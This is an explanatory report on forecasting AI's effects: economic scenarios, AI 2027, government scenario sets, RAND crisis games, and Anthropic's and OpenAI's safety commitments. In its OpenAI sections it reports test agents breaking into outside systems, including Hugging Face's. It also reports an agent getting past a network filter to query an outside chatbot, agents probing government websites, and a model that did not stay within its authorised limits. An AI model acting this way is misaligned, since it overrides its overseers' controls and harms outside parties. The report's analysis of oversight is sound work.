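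Labour-market effects in national data are also relatively muted despite rapid growth in AI use, according to Korinek and colleagues, and the evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations is mixed. Like the earlier Danish figures, these findings fit both a future of modest change and the start of a much larger one. Almost all of the difference between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appears after 2027, so ordinary employment figures from 2026 cannot show which one is under way.

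Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI will become extremely good but will enter the economy more slowly. Slow adoption does not show that research inside AI companies is slow, because the two may depend on different capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are needed for the feedback loop. An AI system might become very good at speeding up computer code, where a program can check the result, but remain mediocre at negotiating contracts.

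### Why the models give conditional forecasts

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They calculate what would follow if, for example, AI affected half of all tasks and people used it for 60% of the instances of those tasks. Most of their values for 2030 are assumptions informed by past studies. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) likewise notes that Anthropic does not say which future is more likely.

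In a survey of 10,980 American adults that accompanied the paper, the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario. But respondents disagreed widely about how much faster AI would make a suitable task. A quarter gave answers equivalent to a gain of 9% or less, and another quarter expected AI to make the work at least 2.8 times as fast. With the median answers for capability and adoption, the simple formula gives a productivity gain of about 1% for the first figure and 11% for the second, a difference that comes entirely from the uncertain estimate of speed.

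The equations are also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks depend on one another, so work that only people can do holds back the rest. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model without this limit. Its builders accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue that fast enough automation could overcome them. Korinek has also co-written a model that can produce explosive growth driven by research, which the Anthropic Institute's equations cannot do. An economist can reasonably use both because they address different questions, but if an official treated either as a prediction, the answer would depend on which model the official chose.

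Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage can depend on one assumption, how much capital is available. In the substantial scenario, the average wage in 2030 is about 2% higher than it would be without AI. It would be 5.5% higher if investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, and it could be lower than without AI if capital were scarce enough.

Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test influential forecasting models, much as other institutions already test climate and economic models. Anthropic's model is a good candidate because the company could gain if people believe its products will transform the economy. Outside checks are still needed even though the model forecasts high unemployment in its extreme scenario, which does little to promote the company.

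The models are still useful to planners for deciding what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Based on the inputs Korinek and colleagues use, planners could also record how often firms use AI for a task, how often it replaces the worker, and how long displaced workers take to find jobs in other occupations. A government that saw AI's share of all work start doubling every ten months could bring forward its help for displaced workers before the unemployment rate rose.

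## Written scenarios and crisis games

Korinek and colleagues describe each of their futures with a few numbers. A written scenario describes a possible future as a sequence of events in which companies, governments and the public react to one another. People usually write scenarios to work out consequences and find gaps in existing plans, and they don't have to claim that the events will happen. A school fire drill can likewise reveal a locked exit even if nobody expects a fire.

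Some writers of AI scenarios tell a single detailed story, and others describe several contrasting worlds. In a crisis game, players face a scenario together and decide how to respond.

### AI 2027, a single detailed story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that begins in mid-2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat its American rivals and a Chinese company, DeepCent. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

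*AI 2027* states that its goal was predictive accuracy, whereas most scenario writers say they are not making predictions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, explains that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if that hypothesis is unlikely. The authors tried to make the scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

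The AI Futures Project considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, which is different from thinking that AGI would probably arrive by then. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and 45% to later years or never. 2027 is then the most likely single year, yet there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2027 or never, and the median is 2029. Several newspapers missed this distinction, and the group complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that reporters wrote as if it had been confident about 2027.

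### How the story compared with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions for 2025. It estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the story, so a year of the story took about 18 months in reality.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
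| AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October |
| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-year | 74.5% |
| Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |

The prediction for the programming test was clearly wrong. The best score was 72% at the time, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Most of the predictions without numbers were more accurate. As in the story, AI agents that run errands on a computer struggled to find users, while agents that write code began to change programmers' work.

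The 65% figure depends on several choices. The authors averaged the results by category because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%. They also found that AI's time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The authors also graded their own predictions. One reader gave a lower grade to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because the authors had never said how often that was.

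In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The two figures are not directly comparable because the update dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. They thought the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was very accurate, but the chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. They saw no sign that the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects and putting heavy effort into acquiring chips, as the mid-2026 chapter predicted. The chapter also predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, but they don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has met that standard.

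Using a single figure for pace assumes that events are following the scenario at a different speed, so the figure can't show where they have departed from it. For example, if China never makes the predicted effort, the later chapters about an international race may be wrong however fast AI improves.

One of the hardest tests comes at the end of 2026, when, on the corrected curve, AI should complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success. The best result METR had published by May was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take 5.3 doublings, or one about every 45 days, which is twice as fast as METR's recent trend. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even METR's trend is too optimistic about real work. Citing internal data from OpenAI and Google, he says that OpenAI's time horizon on its own research tasks grew much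 more slowly between June and October than either the story or METR's trend implied. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The authors also kept revising their forecasts. The table gives the year by which each of the two main forecasters thought AGI was 50% likely to arrive. By "AGI" they mean AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

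| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median forecast of 2027 when work on the first draft began, but by publication his median was later than the date in the story. Lifland moved his date later partly because of corrections to the team's forecasting model and partly because of the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

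The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The August update contains a simple method for forecasting that milestone. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at leading companies twice as fast. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That takes about 21 months, which puts the milestone around May 2028. The date is sensitive to the estimate of the present speed-up. If it were only 1.04,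 which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave much the same date as two others, which used time horizons and company revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They also decided that their future forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

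After METR's November report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but gives a lower chance than the group does, somewhat under 50%, of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027. He advises against any plan that needs more time than this or that fails if the decisive events come later. A government that had tied its plans to Kokotajlo's median would have had to move them both earlier and later within about a year.

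### Contrasting worlds from Britain and the OECD

The British government first wrote AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced them three years later. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds that officials can use to test their policies.

| World in 2030 | Progress in AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | Law, public opposition and unreliable systems limit AI's use, and few jobs disappear |
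| Open Frontier | slows | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | continues | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | continues | AI displaces many cognitive workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | accelerates sharply | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and systems with hidden goals control critical infrastructure |

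The office built its first set of scenarios from five uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. Analysts checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new set, the office made job losses a separate uncertainty, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six scales.

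The scales separate factors that a single story tends to blend. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. Suppose a ministry plans to prevent AI-assisted attacks by asking a few leading companies to refuse dangerous requests. This might work in Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier an attacker could download a model that nobody can recall. The ministry can find this weakness without knowing which scenario is more likely, which the office does not estimate. The office also leaves new British policy out of the scenarios so that officials can add their own and consider what would change.

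Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of how fast AI's capabilities will improve. Their working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

- If progress stalls, AI can do tasks that take people hours, but it is unreliable and needs a lot of supervision.
- If progress slows, it can do clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
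- If progress continues, it can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month.
- If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work.

Some written scenarios score AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and add eight variations, such as AI that remains forgetful or can work only in digital settings. This is useful because progress may be uneven. A hospital would need different plans for an AI that can diagnose patients but not handle instruments and for one that can do both.

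Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four paths, and gave no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress. AI has improved since then, so it can no longer level off where it stood in October 2025, but it could still level off somewhat higher.

Neither set can be graded as *AI 2027* was by its authors. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of several worlds, so almost any outcome would be consistent with its set. This would be a serious fault in a forecast, but it matters less in a policy test, where the aim is to see whether a plan would survive each world.

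### RAND's crisis games

In a crisis game, a player has to say who will order the response and under what authority, whereas someone reading a scenario can assume that "the government" will respond.

RAND's AI games use a method called "The Day After". According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND had used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons before applying it to attacks on information systems in 1995. The 1995 game set Iran against the United States and its allies in a conflict around 2000 over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran it six times in about five months and refined its ideas after each run.

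The current series, Infinite Potential, applies the method to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each crisis as both an immediate threat to American security or prosperity and a sign that a much larger change is under way. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and asks the players what the crisis means. In the four games described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players acted as a committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response.

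RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Each typically had ten to sixteen players and lasted two hours. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Their main concerns, with RAND's most closely related recommendations, were:

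| What players found lacking or feared | What RAND recommends |
|---|---|
| Retraining and unemployment systems could not keep up with mass job losses | Monitor the labour market in real time, approve emergency fiscal tools in advance, and run pilots of shorter working weeks and a universal basic income |
| Income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose | Coordinate taxes on AI between countries, so that capital does not simply move |
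| A few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight | Evaluate AI systems independently, and write playbooks for dealing with these companies |

A playbook sets out in advance who will do what in a given situation. The actions here range from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention in a company. Players found no good answer to competition with China. Faster adoption of AI could worsen unrest at home, but with slower adoption the United States could lose economic and political ground.

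A companion report from RAND also covers 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, in which AGI advances faster than governments can manage it. Each game used one of five scenarios: one on energy in Europe, one on energy in Korea, and three called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. Players again identified capabilities and playbooks that institutions would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control were all at risk. The needs vary with the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads among the capabilities proposed after its games.

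The two reports together cover between 30 and 52 different games. Their totals add up to 52, but some games may be counted twice, because both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap. At least four games in the companion report cannot be duplicates, because they used scenarios that the economic report does not cover.

### How much the games can establish

Players in nearly every game in the economic report warned that AGI could displace workers faster than existing programmes could respond. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RAND had invited them to discuss an economic or social crisis caused by AI. The designers built a crisis into every game, so running more games would not help estimate how likely one is.

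Games are better evidence about missing powers and unclear responsibilities. Suppose one player expects the commerce department to order a company to shut down a dangerous model, but the player representing that department thinks this is a job for the courts. A lawyer can check afterwards whether anyone has that power. If nobody does, the gap is real even if the scenario was far-fetched.

The games are a much weaker test of remedies. In a two-hour game, ten to sixteen players have an average of 7.5 to 12 minutes each, even with no time spent explaining the scenario. They can propose a universal basic income, but they cannot observe whether it keeps people out of poverty or how voters react to the cost. RAND recommends testing such measures in pilot programmes, which could provide that evidence. Many players were former officials, who may know how government works but not what today's staff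 would do. RAND also used an AI tool to combine the notes from the games before people reviewed the result, and such a summary may make the discussions appear more unanimous than they were.

Girven, a co-author of the economic report, compares the games to the feedback that keeps a machine under control. The comparison is only partly right, because the players respond to a crisis that RAND has invented rather than to actual conditions. Their responses provide feedback about the institutions more than about the AI.

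### Vivid stories and chosen crises

Adding an event to a story often makes the story more convincing, though it can never make the whole story more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. *The rise of the futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) warns that policymakers who use fictional scenarios may fix on one story, absorb its hidden assumptions, and round off probabilities. The newspaper coverage of *AI 2027* supports this warning, because reporters took 2027 as a firm date despite several statements stressing the uncertainty.

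Lifland answers that specific claims are worth examining even when the whole story is unlikely. Detail also made the grading possible, because nobody could have calculated a pace from the statement that AI will advance rapidly. Planners can use one part of a story without believing the rest. The prediction about security against criminal hackers, for example, gives a government something to check at real companies, whatever that government thinks about superintelligence. Montgomery and Nelson also want to keep fiction, but they advise its users to state which ideas come from it, consult experts and include threats that already exist.

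The other worry is that whoever designs a scenario chooses the crisis, and therefore which weaknesses people will find. CFG, a European think tank, acknowledges that its own AI scenarios reflect expert judgement and practical constraints as well as structured methods, and that its approach may not suit other studies. Even the lowest capability score in the British set means AI substantially better than today's, so a ministry that used only this set would never test a plan against the plateau that Hobbs and colleagues consider plausible. The Government Office for Science also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. It acknowledges that capability could rise while adoption stays low, but none of its five worlds explores this combination, which worries some forecasters most.

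Sarma and colleagues defend choosing scenarios, and recommend that planners concentrate on those that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially ones for which nobody has prepared. Engineers likewise crash-test cars at high speed to find weaknesses, not to measure how often people crash. This justifies choosing severe scenarios, but not choosing only sudden ones. Planners can look for missing combinations more systematically, with a computer if necessary. They could also add a game about a slow transition, in which a minister has to defend the budget for AI emergencies after ten years without an emergency.

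## Safety commitments that have met the events they planned for

The largest AI companies have published plans for dangers that their future models might create, and some of those dangers have now appeared. The plans are mostly if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a specified safety measure if a specified AI capability appears. Unlike promises made in a crisis game, these concern real models and cost money to keep.

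### A promise without a date

An if-then commitment needs a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a safety measure to take if it has. For example, a company might promise to protect its model better against theft once the model can help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests to tripwires. The commitment specifies who will act and how, and it applies whether the capability arrives in 2027 or 2040. Whoever writes the commitment still has to predict which capabilities will be dangerous and which measures will be enough.

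The company also has to notice the capability before it does harm, and models keep improving between tests. One solution is a buffer between the level that triggers an alarm and the level that is dangerous. Suppose the company tests its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and sets the alarm at one sixth of the dangerous level. A model that just avoids the alarm at one test will be at most four sixths of the way to the dangerous level at the next. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer. It dropped the fixed number in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one.

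### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) set out the first version of this policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put its own models at level 2. Level 3 was for a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could complete half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic pledged to pause if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to make them safe. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Under the 2023 version, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's.

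| Promise in September 2023 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Apply level 3 safeguards to models that need them | Applied them from May 2025 |
| Define the tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model | Dropped the promise in March 2025 |
| Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Removed the promise in February 2026 |

Level 3 is the best example of a commitment that worked. Anthropic had named biological weapons as its first concern in 2023, so it foresaw the threshold. Its tests never clearly showed that a model had crossed that threshold, but Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, including programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In the same month, however, it narrowed the security standard. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective from 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic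 argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from employees stealing the model. That may be correct, but companies are obviously tempted to relax a standard just before they have to meet it.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to trouble with thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

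Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND study had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic now argues in the policy that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do leading safety research. This collective action argument is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, when it promised to pause regardless of what they did. Anthropic also acknowledges in the July 2026 version that the situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew its most demanding promise before any event had forced the company to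 keep or break it.

The new promises to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it will also delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The first condition will seldom hold, because the AI Futures Project put the top American companies zero to two months apart in 2025. The second requires Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors' private safety work. In other cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

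Anthropic replaced some of the old requirements with public goals, which it calls non-binding. One was to build an internal system that finds "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can evidently produce useful work, although Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether the company had met it.

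### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research shows how hard it is to write a usable condition for a safety commitment. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to progress at twice its earlier rate, with automation plausibly a major cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if developers used to increase effective computing power ninefold each year, they would now have to increase it 9<sup>2</sup>, or 81-fold.

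METR's November estimate for Anthropic was also about twice the earlier pace. With the same ninefold baseline, its range runs from an annual gain of 9<sup>1.3</sup>, or about 17-fold, to 9<sup>3</sup>, or 729-fold. That range is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The estimate also doesn't match the threshold exactly, because the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole and not only well-defined tasks.

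Anthropic had revised this threshold in July to specify that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The revision follows from the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of a runaway acceleration. Under the revised threshold, AI could do most of a company's research without crossing this part of it, if research became harder at the same time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this revision and a change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

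Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, says the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the first stage of training moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that the company assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before it began. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company may extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January.

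Reports differ on what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would hold back finished products as well as future ones. Either way, Anthropic slowed down nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rates models' capabilities in several areas, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards.

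The first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The levels did not fit this event well. The framework explicitly required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when the harm happened, so detecting a Critical model sooner would not have helped.

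In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for a different model, the future GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the July incident, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI tested its safeguards further. Reuters reported that month that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it had also acted before it was sure, strengthening safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

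On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the July incident and the evidence about Astra as the reasons. Axios reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run of such training stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework had described this danger quite precisely in advance, and OpenAI detected it before release, about three and a half weeks after its first warning. But detection before release may be too late for a Critical model, because the safeguards have to be in place during development.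 Astra may have had the capability for some time before anyone tested for it.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical. The framework allows this if safeguards make the risk small enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber functions and warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a company has "sufficiently" reduced a risk than whether it has kept a promise not to release a model, particularly when the company makes that judgement itself.

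OpenAI paused again later in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

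On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The High and Critical levels measure a model's capabilities, not its tendencies, so a capability threshold does not appear to have caused the decision.

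### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Someone has to run the tests and interpret them. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to the company's head of safety.

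Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now considers all the risks together. This arrangement may work well for a danger that falls within one area, such as Astra's hacking ability, but it could work less well for one that spans several, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. The later pauses show that OpenAI could still act on a warning after the reorganisation, but they don't show whether it would notice a danger that spans several areas.

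### Whether the commitments worked

On an optimistic reading, both companies gave up time and potential revenue for safety. OpenAI paused training twice and held back a finished model, and Anthropic postponed its next model. Anthropic also says that it built better safeguards because of its policy, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require published plans for catastrophic risks.

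*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Amodei made a similar case to the critic Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including strict filtering of biology requests and a delay to its Mythos model. Thezvi accepts that the losses were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of these decisions.

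The pessimistic reading is that companies keep their commitments only until doing so becomes too burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word in February. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The complaint against Anthropic is reasonable even though the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Other people cannot plan around a promise that a company can remove whenever keeping it looks likely to hurt the company.

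The commitments deserve less credit for the pauses than the optimistic reading suggests. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems has many other reasons to stop, including lawsuits and the prospect of regulation. The evidence about Astra's capabilities was one of two reasons OpenAI gave in August. Reports of the September pause and the shelved release point to incidents and poor test results, and Anthropic described its delay as voluntary. Level 3 and the early restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the commitments changed what companies did.

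Still, the promises had some value. Anthropic could apply level 3 at what it called reasonable cost, and the work was well under way when it changed the rest of the policy. The record so far suggests that companies will keep commitments that are not too burdensome and may slow down for weeks. The withdrawn pledge was to pause, possibly until a safety problem was solved, and nobody has yet seen a leading company do that while its competitors carried on. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a year's delay could leave a company well behind its competitors.

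### Why thresholds make poor automatic switches

Sarma and colleagues advise governments against treating indicators of AI progress as tripwires that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional examinations and tests that researchers had designed to stay difficult for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any of these results. They argue that people struggle to specify thresholds in advance and dispute their importance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

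The examples are not quite a fair test of if-then commitments, since no government had promised to act when a machine passed a bar exam. The companies' experience is better evidence, and it partly supports the warning. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, and OpenAI's most alarming incident in July happened below its Critical level. But a disputed threshold can still be useful. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic applied level 3 because it was unsure about the biological one.

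An uncertain threshold can trigger a review instead of a fixed response. In 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for AI that could survive and copy itself into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. This avoids an expensive reaction to a false alarm, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure another opportunity to decide that nothing needs to change. As a compromise, a modest measure such as restricting access could start automatically while the review takes place.

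### Plans that competitors do not share

Each of these policies covers one company. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they concentrate on preventing failures and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators should respond together if prevention fails. If a model escaped to another company's computers, the people responsible might never have discussed who should act.

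Companies have little incentive to close this gap, because one company pays for a precaution that benefits everyone. Uncertain thresholds make the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contributed much less to preventing a catastrophe when they did not know the threshold for it.

Companies may fail to cooperate on preventing a disaster when they don't know how many precautions are needed. Suppose a disaster would cost each of five companies 10 units, and a precaution costs each company 4. If everyone knows that exactly five precautions are needed and four companies have taken theirs, the fifth saves 10 by spending 4. Now suppose the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. The fifth precaution then raises the chance of success by only a tenth, so the company spends 4 for an expected gain of 1. Each company therefore has a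 reason to leave the work to the others, even though each would gain an expected 5 units for its 4 if all five acted.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to possible crises. A public authority would describe scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would register what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then find gaps and duplicated work. The registry could also help with Anthropic's new conditional promises, which depend on evidence about competitors' safety measures. It would be a more modest step than proposals, including Amodei's, to slow the whole industry.

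Mengesha thinks publishing the plans might improve coordination even without a legal duty to follow them. The proposal also includes financial bonds that an organisation would lose if its declared trigger occurred and it failed to act. Such a bond would not have protected Anthropic's original pledge, because the company withdrew the pledge before the trigger occurred. The authority would therefore also need rules about changing a plan, such as a year's notice before a company could weaken a promise.

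## Methods for planning without a forecast

An AI company's safety commitment covers a few dangers its staff have already identified. A government preparing for the whole transition has to choose among far more measures, from training inspectors to writing emergency laws, without knowing how fast AI will improve or spread. Water engineers and defence planners have faced similar choices for decades. Some of them now start by comparing plans and use a forecast only at the end, if at all.

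### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out robust decision making, a method for comparing long-term policies by computer. Analysts start from the plans and look for the futures in which each would fail, instead of looking for the plan that does best in the most likely future, as in ordinary analysis.

Analysts begin by listing the actions a government could take, the uncertain factors outside its control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. For AI, an action might be a retraining programme, an uncertain factor might be how often firms use AI, and a measure might be unemployment. Korinek and colleagues' equations could supply one set of relationships, and an analyst who distrusted them could add another. The work then has four steps:

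1. List the candidate plans.
2. Run each plan through many futures, from hundreds to millions. Each future combines one set of values for the uncertain factors with one account of how the world works.
3. Find the futures in which each plan does badly, and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the plan to remove the weakness, and test it again.

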